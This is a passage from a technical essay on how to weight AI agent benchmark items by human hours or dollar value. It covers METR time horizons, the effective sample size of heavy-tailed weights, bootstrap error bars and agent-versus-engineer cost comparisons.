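By July 2026 OpenAI had stopped using the test. It said in the GPT-5.6 report that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say how many. If half of the problems were impossible, a score of 5.8% on all of them would be 11.6% on the solvable ones, which is still low. One plausible cause is that the original team could launch new runs and question colleagues, whereas the model only had old files. Choosing problems that caused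 long delays may even favour unsolvable ones, because the team would often have needed less than a day to find a fault that the existing logs explained.

The Astra card also omits the test. The closest remaining test is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, which uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. GPT-5.5 scored a median of 50.5%, and OpenAI reports 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs.

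The gap between 5.8% and 78% doesn't measure progress, since the models and the problems both differ. Bugs were chosen for the debugging test based on how much of researchers' time they took, and a bug can take someone two days without holding up anyone else. Still, GPT-5.5 scored about 50% on the debugging test, while the best stated result on the bottlenecks at around the same time was under 6%. The impossible problems explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

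The grading in one part of the debugging test comes close to measuring delay cost. When OpenAI compared results for short and long bugs, it counted any help that would unblock the researcher as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause. This is a reasonable way to measure how much waiting an agent could end, but it overstates how much labour the agent could replace, because a person still has to finish the repair.

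### The case against value weights

A lab learns what a ticket was worth only after the fact. The invented fix is worth $10,000 because 2,000 GPUs happened to be running when the fault hit. Value weights also favour repairs over prevention. If an engineer notices a bad setting and changes it before launch, no cluster stands idle, so there is no loss to record. That ticket would get almost no weight, while the ticket of a colleague who missed the same setting and repaired it the next day would be valued at thousands of dollars. An hour-weighted score treats the two tickets as equal if they took the same time.

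Another problem is that a lab usually sets the values of its own internal tickets. Hours have some of the same problem. To compare short and long bugs, OpenAI relied on what it calls "very rough estimates" of how long an experienced researcher would have needed. But a rough number of hours may be off by a factor of two or three, while the value of the hypothetical fix ranged from $1,200 to $50,000 depending on the method.

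This freedom matters because labs use their internal tests to make safety decisions. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement is performance equivalent to that of a strong mid-career research engineer, and it reports that Astra's score of 78.05% on the debugging test is below the level that would indicate this. A company might want a high score to impress customers or a low one to stay below a threshold. With value weights, it could get either one by changing its assumptions about a few expensive tickets, without misreporting any results.

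The most basic objection is that the price of compute has nothing to do with how hard a task is. If the rental price of a GPU fell from $2.50 to $1.25 an hour, the invented fix would be worth $5,000 instead of $10,000, and the score of an agent that makes it would drop from 67% to 55%, even though the agent was just as capable as before. Cluster size also changes the value of a fix without changing its difficulty. At $2.50 an hour, one wrong line in a configuration file costs $500 if it stops 20 GPUs for 10 hours and $50,000 if it stops 2,000, but finding the line may be equally easy in both cases. An agent could get a very high score by fixing trivial faults on large clusters.

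Value weights are useful when a lab is deciding where to use an agent first. A lab would pay for an agent that prevents a $50,000 loss, even if the fault behind it is trivial. The weights are much less useful for showing how much of the lab's engineering the agent could take over, because ninety percent of the value at risk may come from a handful of short tickets, while most of the engineers' time goes to work that isn't holding up a cluster.

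An evaluator who wants both kinds of information can report two scores, one using payroll prices and one using hardware values. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's results should set the hardware values, state the assumed next-best outcome for each expensive ticket, and fix one GPU price for the whole set. Where the next-best outcome is unclear, the evaluator can use a low and a high value, such as $10,000 and $50,000 for the fix, and report the score under each.

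## Whether items that took people longer are harder for agents

Weighting items by hours or price changes a benchmark's result only if the agent does better or worse on items with more weight than on those with less. An evaluator should therefore check how the agent's success varies with an item's hours or price before setting any weights.

### The identity that decides whether weights matter

The link between the weighted score *S* and the pass rate *P* follows from the definition of covariance. For *n* items with weights *w*, results *s* and an average weight of *w̄*, the covariance is the average of the product of weight and result minus the product of their averages:

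$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i s_i - \bar{w}P$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the weighted score by *n* turns the bottom into *w̄* and the top into *w̄P* + Cov(*w*, *s*), so

$$S = \frac{\bar{w}P + \mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}} = P + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar{w}}$$

When every item either passes or fails, the covariance equals *P*(1 − *P*) times the difference between the average weight of the passed items and that of the failed ones.

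In the Remote Labor Index, the six projects that Manus completed cost $287 on average, and the other 234 cost $608. The covariance between completion and price is 0.025 × 0.975 × (287 − 608), or about −7.8 dollars. Dividing by the average price of $600 gives −1.3 percentage points, the difference between Manus's 1.2% share of the dollars and its 2.5% automation rate.

Chance could produce a gap like this. A few expensive projects pull the average price far above the median of $200, so six projects drawn at random would usually average less than $600. If prices follow a log-normal distribution, their average would be $287 or less about 30% of the time.

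The gap also depends on how unequal the weights are. The covariance is the correlation *r* between weight and success multiplied by their two standard deviations, so

$$S - P = r \cdot \frac{\sigma_w}{\bar{w}} \cdot \sigma_s$$

For the 220 public GDPval tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues report a mean of 9.49 hours and a standard deviation of 13.75. Because some tasks are much longer than the rest, weighting by hours can change the win rate by several points even if the correlation between hours and winning is too weak to notice on a scatter plot. A correlation of −0.1 would lower Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 47.6% by 0.1 × 1.45 × 0.5, or about 7 points, where 1.45 is the standard deviation of hours divided by their mean and 0.5 is roughly the standard deviation of the win-or-lose outcome.

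### How METR computes a time horizon

METR uses the same relationship for a different purpose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then ran agents on them. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the current suite has 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, five research-engineering tasks, and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which suits a measure of difficulty but leaves out the hours people spent on failed attempts.

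For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. The number *α* reflects the agent's general ability, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon is

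$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The log-odds of an 80% success rate are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (*α* − 1.39)/*β*. With times in minutes, an agent with *α* = 3 and *β* = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 6.5 minutes.

The horizon means less as the curve gets flatter, because *β* is in the denominator and small changes in *α* then move the horizon more. If *α* rises by 0.1, the agent's success rate rises by about 2.5 percentage points on tasks it completes half the time. This lengthens the horizon by 12% when *β* = 0.6 and doubles it when *β* = 0.1. If *β* is zero, the curve never crosses 50%, and no horizon exists. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) therefore explicitly assumes that success always falls as human time rises.

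In METR's suite, agents generally succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve to the relationship between success and human time. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

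Human time also leaves a lot of a task's difficulty unexplained. When METR ran the same model on the same task several times, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in only about 60% of cases if human time alone determined a model's chance of success and the runs were independent. Evidently, one task can be easy for a model while another that takes people just as long is nearly impossible for it.

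Researchers have not settled why success falls with length. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of human work. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a curve fitted across different tasks cannot establish this either. If the half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the others, nearly all the successes on ten-hour tasks come from the easier kind, so the combined curve flattens even though the risk stays constant within every task. The weighted score is the same whether the risk declines within tasks or the tasks differ in difficulty, but the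 two explanations lead to different predictions for items longer than any in the test.

METR also has the least data on long tasks. The current suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when METR (2026) released it in January, but only five had measured human times. Experts estimated the rest. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents passed more of the suite. Fixing one modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

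*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were weaker on tasks that needed judgment. For example, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful. People's times on the added tasks are again at least partly estimates.

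### Evidence that success falls with length

Outside software, win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer. Part of the decline may come from the grading. A model wins by matching an expert's deliverable, and an expert who spent three days on a report probably set a higher standard than one who spent an hour.

In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic found that estimated success on requests customers' software sent to Claude through the API fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. For comparison, Anthropic cites METR horizons of 2 hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5.

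These figures are less independent than they look, because Claude estimated both the human time and the success of each request from the transcripts. If requests that went badly also looked like longer jobs to Claude, its estimates would account for some of the decline. Customers also presumably avoid sending long jobs that they expect to fail, which would make the decline look smaller than it is.

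The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work show much shorter horizons than METR's tests do. He blames benchmarks that favour tasks with a clear-cut result. His objection concerns the length of tasks agents can handle, so it does not count against the idea that agents do worse on longer tasks.

### Evidence that length matters little

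The largest study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), found a much gentler slope. It tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of work tasks, based on more than 6,000 task descriptions from O\*NET. Experienced workers reported how long each example would take and rated the responses from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits. The models reached that level 60% of the time. For each tenfold increase in reported time, the log-odds of acceptance fell by 0.27, equivalent to a drop of about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate.

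Doubling a task's length therefore lowers the success rate by only about two points, so any model that gains two points has doubled its time horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that horizons in their data double every 2.7 months, although success rose by only 8 to 10 points a year. For this reason, they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

The Center for AI Safety found even less of a decline in pass rates on the Remote Labor Index in 2026. When its researchers grouped the projects by the hours that freelancers reported, the pass rates of several models were flat to slightly rising as hours increased. They declined to compute a time horizon because the method assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, which they accept for coding but not for remote work in general. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional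 but impossible for current models. The models can also finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

| Evidence | Source of the human time | Who judged success | Success as human time rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Timed attempts and some expert estimates | Automatic scoring | Log-odds fall by 1.08 per tenfold rise |
| API requests (Anthropic) | Claude's estimates | Claude | About 60% under one hour, about 45% over five |
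| GDPval | Task writers' reports | Experts in the occupation | Highest up to two hours, then a steady fall |
| Occupational tasks (Mertens and colleagues) | Workers' reports | Experienced workers | Log-odds fall by 0.27 per tenfold rise |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' reports | Trained evaluators | Flat to slightly rising |

Mertens and colleagues calculated the METR slope from METR's data to compare it with their own. The difference between the slopes is large enough to determine whether weighting is worthwhile. For example, an agent might complete half of the 10-hour items in a benchmark with equal numbers of 1-hour, 10-hour and 100-hour items. With METR's slope, it would complete about 75% of the 1-hour items and 25% of the 100-hour items, giving it a pass rate of 50% and an hour-weighted score of 28%. With the slope from the survey, it would complete 57% and 43%, and its pass rate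 would still be 50%, but its weighted score would be 44%.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Mixing several kinds of work can hide a decline that exists within each of them. In this invented benchmark, the agent is bad at music projects, which are mostly short, and better at data projects, which are mostly long:

| Kind of project | 2-hour projects completed | 20-hour projects completed |
|---|---|---|
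| Music | 8 of 80 (10%) | 0.4 of 20 on average (2%) |
| Data | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both | 16 of 100 (16%) | 16.4 of 100 (16.4%) |

In both music and data work, agents' success rate falls by at least half on items that took people longer, but it stays about the same when the two kinds of work are combined. Weighting items by hours lowers the music score from 8.4% to 4.3% and the data score from 24% to 20.5%, but leaves the overall score at about 16%.

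*InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks from six families. Within a family, success was 43 percentage points lower on the longest task than on the shortest. However, the paper measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, which may predict an agent's difficulties better than the time a person takes.

Mixing probably explains part of the Remote Labor Index result, but not the survey result. When Mertens and colleagues adjusted for occupation and other differences, the slope was even flatter, between −0.17 and −0.25. When they estimated each job family separately, the slope was −0.29 for computer and mathematical work and −0.34 for architecture and engineering. In about half of the families, including legal work, they could not distinguish it from zero.

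Errors in the hours also flatten a curve, because some items recorded as long were really short, and vice versa. But to reduce METR's slope to the one Mertens and colleagues found, the median error in the survey would have to be a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. The GDPval hours are reports too, and success still falls as they increase. The survey also has fewer very short tasks than METR's suite, but dropping METR's shortest tasks changed METR's slope only from −1.08 to −0.99.

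Help during the work can make long tasks easier. Anthropic's fitted line for success rate reaches 50% at about 19 hours in Claude.ai conversations, where people can correct Claude as it works, compared with 3.5 hours for single API requests. The 19 hours is an extrapolation, and people also choose different tasks on the two services. The 2026 agents in the Remote Labor Index had a reviewing agent to send their work back, which may have had a similar effect. In the survey, the models answered a single self-contained prompt without help, so feedback cannot explain its gentle slope.

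The kind of output looks more important. METR's tasks have an automatic scorer, and a long software task has more places where one mistake can make the whole result fail. The Remote Labor Index asks for animations, 3D models and audio, and agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with length. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables at launch and corrupted files, which ruin a project of any length, in 17.6%. Nguyen and Fithian also mention that METR found only a low correlation between human time and success when it tried its method on video-understanding tasks.

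Mertens and colleagues suspect that this difference in tasks explains more than the others. Their survey limited responses to 700 words, although the average task in its computer and mathematical family takes people 20 hours. A response that short could contain a plan or a short program, but hardly 20 hours of software work. The workers may have reported the hours for a larger job than the accepted text covered.

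The Remote Labor Index is also too small to rule out a gentle decline in success as projects get longer. If success fell at METR's rate, about 26 of Fable 5's 38 completed projects would come from the shorter half of the benchmark and 12 from the longer half. At the survey's rate, the split would be about 21 to 17. A flat or rising pattern is hard to reconcile with an expected split of 26 to 12, but chance could easily produce one if the expected split were 21 to 17.

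METR's suite is the closest match to engineering tickets with hidden tests, and the Center for AI Safety accepts that longer coding work is harder for AI. Weighting such tickets by hours will probably give a score well below the pass rate. In a benchmark of mixed freelance work, weighting by hours may change the score very little.

### What to plot before choosing weights

The evaluator should first plot success against human time on a log scale, with the items grouped into size classes. The plot should show the number of items in each class and distinguish timed hours from estimated ones. The fitted curve should be free to bend or rise, because a straight line would have hidden the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. Each kind of work with enough items should have its own curve, and its own score if the curves differ.

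For benchmarks on which many agents have been tested, Nguyen and Fithian suggest another plot, which shows each item's difficulty, estimated from all the agents' results, against log human time. They compare the trend with a line on which human time would explain half of the variation in difficulty. If the trend is flatter than this line, human time is a poor guide to what agents find hard. Hours can still be the right weights for estimating a share of labour, because they measure the work people did whether or not agents find it hard.

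A log scale can also hide the items that matter most to the weighted score, because the covariance uses the hours or dollars themselves. Suppose success is flat up to 40 hours and then falls sharply. On a log plot, this may look like a few stray points at the right-hand edge, even though those items may hold half the hours. A plot of success against cumulative hours, with the items sorted from shortest to longest, gives each item a width proportional to its weight, so the plot's average height is the weighted score.

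The evaluator should repeat these plots for each new agent, because the slope may change. In the survey, newer models did better by about the same amount at every task length, while larger models gained mainly on short tasks. An improvement mainly on short tasks would raise the pass rate more than it would raise the hour-weighted score.

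## Combining items into one score when a few carry most of the weight

In most collections of paid work, a few very large items account for much of the hours or money, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. A weighted score then depends mainly on how the agent does on those items. Even if the agent's success were unrelated to item size, so that the pass rate and the weighted score estimated the same number, the weighted score would be less precise. An evaluator can work out the loss of precision before running any agent, because it depends mostly on the weights.

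### Effective sample size

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of completing each of *n* independent items. The variance of its pass rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In a weighted score, each item adds *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of its share of the total weight, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = p(1-p)\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same variance:

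$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1 + (\sigma_w/\bar{w})^2}$$

Here *σ_w* is the standard deviation of the weights and *w̄* is their mean. The formula comes from Leslie Kish, a statistician who worked on surveys that weight some respondents more than others. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on a survey-weighting package, gives it in both forms. The effective sample size is *n* when the weights are equal, and it falls towards 1 as one item's share of the total weight approaches 100%. If one item has a share *m* of the weight, the effective sample size stays below 1/*m*², however many small items the evaluator adds.

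| Weights for the invented tickets | Tickets | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Hours | 10 | 3.7 |
| Hours times pay | 10 | 3.0 |
| Hours times pay, plus the cluster fix valued at $50,000 | 11 | 1.3 |

Kish's formula has an important condition. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, explains that it holds for "haphazard" weights, which have no correlation with the outcome. Benchmark weights often do have one, since agents tend to fail longer coding tickets. Once the results are in, the evaluator can use a formula that allows for this:

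$$\mathrm{Var}(S) \approx \frac{\sum_i w_i^2 (s_i - S)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

For the ten tickets weighted by hours, this gives a standard error of 19 points, compared with 24 from Kish's formula. Either error makes a score of 33% nearly useless. Kish's formula is still the right one for planning a benchmark, when there are no results yet.

### The spread of task values in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

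For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues publish the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the task values, which is all the calculation needs. Over the full set of 1,320 tasks, the mean is $391, the standard deviation $1,297 and the maximum $32,029. The standard deviation is 3.31 times the mean, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1{,}320}{1 + 3.31^2} \approx 110$$

| Set and weight | Items | Standard deviation divided by mean | Effective sample size | Share held by the largest item |
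|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, full set, by value | 1,320 | 3.31 | 110 | 6.2% |
| GDPval, full set, by hours | 1,320 | 2.86 | 144 | 5.3% |
| GDPval, public tasks, by value | 220 | 1.50 | 67 | 4.7% |
| GDPval, public tasks, by hours | 220 | 1.45 | 71 | 4.8% |
| Remote Labor Index, by price | 240 | 3.0 (estimated) | 24 | 15.6% |
| Remote Labor Index, by hours | 240 | 2.3 (estimated) | 38 | about 7% |

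The full GDPval set has six times as many tasks as the public one, but its value-weighted score has only 1.6 times the effective sample size. If its values were spread as evenly as the public set's, its effective sample size would be about 400 instead of 110. Part of the shortfall comes from a single $32,029 task, which accounts for 42% of the sum of squared weights. Without it, the effective sample size would be 168. It is probably also the longest task, at 605 hours, because dividing $32,029 by 605 gives a plausible wage of $53 an hour. If the job had really taken half as long as its writer recalled, the effective sample size would be about 152.

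When item weights are heavy-tailed, a small sample often misses the largest items, so its weights look more even than the full collection's. The public set's largest task, for example, is worth $4,114, about an eighth of the largest in the full set. An evaluator who uses a pilot sample to decide how many items to collect will therefore tend to collect too few.

The Remote Labor Index paper gives means and medians but no standard deviations. If the sizes follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean and median are enough. For a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has standard deviation *τ*, the mean is exp(*τ*²/2) times the median, and one plus the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is exp(*τ*²). The second quantity is the square of the first, so

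$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{(\text{mean}/\text{median})^2}$$

Weighted by price, the effective number of projects is 240/(632.60/200)², or about 24. Weighted by hours, it is 240/(28.9/11.5)², or about 38. Some projects lack a price or a completion time, so the usable numbers are lower, about 23 and 32.

The log-normal assumption is well supported for hours, which the Center for AI Safety describes as following a clean log-normal distribution. Nobody has said the same about the prices, but we can check the estimate using the most expensive project. At $22,500, it accounts for 15.6% of the total, so the effective sample size could not exceed 36 even if all the other projects had equal prices. If the others follow a log-normal distribution and this one is added separately, the effective sample size is about 21. The estimate of 24 is therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

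Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, and the standard error of this automation rate is 2.4 points. A price-weighted score of 15.8% would have a standard error of about 7.4 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 30%. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8, which completed 8.33%, is about 2.5 standard errors when projects count equally. The same gap between price-weighted scores would be only 0.8 standard errors, too small to separate the two models. These figures treat the two models' results as independent, and comparing them project by project would be somewhat more precise.

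### Random errors in the weights

Estimated weights usually lower the effective sample size further. If each estimate equals the true weight times a random factor unrelated to that weight, the effective sample size is divided by one plus the squared ratio of the factor's standard deviation to its mean. If the errors are log-normal and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of two of the true weight, the divisor is 1.62. If the GDPval hours were exact and an evaluator replaced them with such estimates, the effective sample size would drop from 144 to 89. If the same share of estimates fell within a factor of three instead, it would drop to 43.

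The published GDPval hours contain reporting errors, so the 144 already reflects part of this loss. Exact hours would probably vary less and give a number above 144.

Estimates that compress the differences between tickets have the opposite effect. Weighting by story points raises the effective sample size of the ten invented tickets from 3.7 to 4.9, but it also moves the score from 33% to 43%. So a higher effective sample size after a change of weights can mean that the score measures the wrong quantity more precisely.

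### Changing the weights

Capping treats every item above some limit as if it were at the limit. The evaluator might choose eight hours, so that no ticket counts for more than a day of work. For the ten invented tickets, the choice of cap moves the score almost all the way from the pass rate to the full hour-weighted score:

| Cap on hours | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 9.5 |
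| 4 | 67% | 7.2 |
| 8 | 53% | 5.9 |
| 12 | 43% | 5.0 |
| None | 33% | 3.7 |

A capped score does not estimate the share of hours. With an eight-hour cap, the three-day pipeline counts as one day, and the agent looks better because it failed the tickets that lost weight. Capping makes more sense for comparing two agents, where a steadier score may be worth some distortion. It also limits the effect of a mistaken time report. The evaluator should set the cap before seeing any results, because the table shows how easy it would be to choose a flattering one.

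Logarithmic weights shrink large items more smoothly, but they make the score depend on the unit of time. The logarithm of a half-hour ticket's hours is negative, so the usual fix is to add 1 first. The agent scores 59% with weights of log(1 + hours) and 72% on the same tickets with log(1 + minutes). Ordinary weights give the same score in either unit because the conversion factor cancels out. A logarithmic weight also has no natural meaning as a share of anything, so it is hard to recommend for a benchmark meant to measure labour.

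The evaluator can report a curve instead of choosing a single rule, such as the score at every cap from the smallest ticket to the largest. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the heavy items. If one agent's curve lies above another's throughout, the choice of cap doesn't affect their order. A curve doesn't provide a single headline number, but people will quote one point on it anyway, so the evaluator should state in advance which point to use for the main question.

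### Changing the sample

It is also possible to keep the hours as weights and collect more of the large items. Size classes are the simplest way to do this. Suppose a team has 1,000 finished tickets in three classes:

| Class | Tickets | Average hours | Share of all hours | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 2 | 31% | 80% |
| Medium | 150 | 10 | 29% | 50% |
| Long | 50 | 40 | 39% | 20% |

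The true weighted score is 48%. A test of 100 tickets sampled in proportion to their number would contain 80 short, 15 medium and 5 long tickets, so the 5 long ones would determine 39% of the score. Weighting each class's measured success rate by its share of hours would give a standard error of 8.1 points. Testing 31 short, 29 medium and 40 long tickets instead, close to the shares of hours, cuts the standard error to 4.3 points without adding tests.

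This method ignores differences within each class. If the agent tends to fail the longest of the long tickets, counting them all as 40 hours makes the score too high. Narrower classes reduce this bias but leave fewer tickets in each.

Sampling in proportion to size takes the idea to its limit. The evaluator lays all the finished tickets end to end on a line measured in hours, picks a random point on the line, and tests the ticket that covers it. A ticket of 24 hours is 48 times as likely to come up as one of half an hour. The chance of picking item *i* is its weight divided by the total, so the expected result of one test is

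$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}\, s_i = S$$

which is the weighted score. The plain pass rate over many such draws therefore estimates the weighted score, with every draw counting once. Its standard error is that of an ordinary pass rate, so 240 draws are worth 240 items.

However, the same 240 draws are then poor evidence about typical tickets. To recover the ordinary pass rate, the evaluator has to give each drawn item a weight of one divided by its size, and these weights are as uneven as the original ones. Sampling in proportion to the square root of size is a compromise. For a large pool with the same spread of prices as the Remote Labor Index, and with success unrelated to price, the log-normal formula gives these effective sample sizes:

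| How the evaluator draws 240 items | For the pass rate | For the price-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 240 | 24 |
| In proportion to the square root of price | 135 | 135 |
| In proportion to price | 24 | 240 |

The design in the middle row looks like the best choice for a benchmark that will report both scores. It reduces each effective sample by less than half, while each of the other designs reduces one of them by nine tenths.

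These methods need a pool much larger than the sample, with a recorded size for every item. They can't fix a finished benchmark, because drawing repeatedly from the existing 240 projects would keep returning the same few expensive ones. In the invented list, 44% of the draws would be the pipeline. The methods also don't help when one item makes up a large part of the real total. If an evaluator drew 100 tasks from GDPval in proportion to value, the $32,029 task would come up about six times, because it accounts for 6% of the value.

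Large tickets are also the hardest to turn into test items because they are more likely to involve several people, changing requirements and results that no hidden test can check. A sample of 40 long tickets may end up being the 40 that were easiest to package, which are probably also easier for the agent.

### Partial credit on large items

Splitting a large ticket into parts that the evaluator can check separately reduces the influence of a single pass or fail. Suppose the 24-hour pipeline were split into six four-hour parts, each with its own tests. If the parts passed or failed independently, the effective sample size of the ten tickets would rise from 3.7 to 9.5. But one agent does all six parts in one attempt, so an early mistake can ruin the later ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between parts, the effective sample size would be 5.3, and with perfect correlation it would stay at 3.7.

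A half-finished pipeline may be useless to the team, so partial credit works best when the parts had value on their own, for instance if the engineer merged them one at a time. The original pull requests would show whether that happened. The evaluator should also take each part's hours from the records instead of dividing the total evenly, since the part the agent can't do may have taken most of the time.

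### How to calculate the error bars

The most practical method is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws *n* items at random from the benchmark's *n* items, putting each back after drawing it, so that some repeat and others are left out, and then computes the weighted score of the new set. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Mazeika and colleagues resample projects this way when they rank agents by head-to-head comparisons, but with only 100 repetitions, so each end of the interval depends on two or three resampled scores. Their table of dollars earned has no error bars.

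Related items should be resampled together. Ten tickets from the same codebase may all fail because the agent can't install one library, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act or step back, resamples whole families of tasks for this reason. For a company's tickets, a family might be a project or a set of tickets with the same cause.

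Coding agents can pass a ticket on one attempt and fail it on the next, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) emphasizes, so running each item only once adds luck to the score. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of completing the invented pipeline ticket, and its other results are certain. A single run would give a score of 33% four times out of five and 78% the fifth time, for an average of 42%. Running the pipeline ticket ten times would cut the standard error from run-to-run variation from about 18 points to under 6, while running the typo ten times would change almost nothing. Evaluators should therefore run heavier items more times and use the average result for each item.

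Extra runs on the same task do not count as extra tasks. GDPval collected three deliverables from each model for each prompt and had three people grade each one, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model on 220 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's win rate of 47.6% would have a standard error of 1.1 points if all the comparisons were independent, and 3.4 points if the nine comparisons on each task always agreed. The true figure lies in between. Weighting tasks by hours would raise the 3.4 points to 5.9.

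This mistake is common. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

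The bootstrap can resample runs or items. *Identical Runs, Different Results* resamples runs and makes clear that its interval holds for a fixed set of evaluation data. This interval shows how much the score would vary if someone repeated the same test. To estimate how much the score would vary on new items, such as next quarter's tickets, a lab needs to resample items, which will usually give a wider interval.

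Manus earned $1,720 in total on the Remote Labor Index, so neither kind of bootstrap resampling can produce a sample in which it succeeds on a $5,000 project. The bootstrap interval around its 1.2% share of the dollars will therefore be too narrow. The formula with haphazard weights gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is probably too large because it treats expensive projects as no harder than cheap ones. For an agent with only a few successes, reporting both the bootstrap interval and this standard error would be more honest than choosing one.

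### Dropping the largest item and checking the ranking

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) showed that removing less than 1% of the data can reverse some findings from prominent economics studies, even when their standard errors are small. In a weighted benchmark, the first item to try removing is the one with the most weight. Removing the pipeline raises the invented agent's score from 33% to 60%. A model with a value-weighted score of 50% on all of GDPval would score about 47% without the largest task if it had passed that task, and 53% if it had failed. Removing the item is only a check, and the item belongs in the final score because the work was real.

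Comparisons between agents need the same check. Suppose another agent completes the five shortest invented tickets and the pipeline. It passes fewer tickets than the original agent (60% against 80%) but has a higher hour-weighted score (54% against 33%). Without the pipeline, its hour-weighted score falls to 17% and the original agent's rises to 60%, so its lead depends entirely on that ticket.

Bootstrapping shows a similar problem if the evaluator scores both agents on the same resampled items each time and counts who wins. With the same items, an unusually hard draw lowers both scores. In this example, the new agent leads on the hours-weighted score in 63% of the resamples, the original agent leads in 36%, and they tie in the rest. Nearly all of the original agent's wins come from resamples that leave out the pipeline.

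An evaluator should not announce a ranking on odds like these. It would be more accurate to report that the original agent completes more tickets, that the new one completed more hours of work in this set, and that the original agent leads on hours too if the pipeline is excluded. The same caution applies to the reversal of Grok 4 and GPT-5 in the Remote Labor Index. Adding more large tickets would help most to settle such a comparison, since another hundred half-hour tickets would add only 50 hours and leave the pipeline with 23% of the weight.

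## Comparing what the agent costs with what the engineer cost

A weighted score leaves out the cost of running the agent, on both completed and failed tasks, and the time people spend checking which tasks it completed. An agent that completes tasks representing a third of the engineer hours may therefore save much less than a third of the engineer cost.

### What belongs on each side

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a short word or a fragment of one. The token bill is the easiest agent cost to record, and many comparisons stop there. A full comparison has four parts:

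| Cost | Agent | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Tokens and tool fees for every attempt, including failed ones | Hours worked, at the employer's full cost |
| Hardware | Experiments the agent runs | Experiments the engineer ran |
| Checking | A person's time reviewing the result | A colleague's time reviewing the change |
| Repair | A person's time finishing or redoing failed work | Rework after the review |

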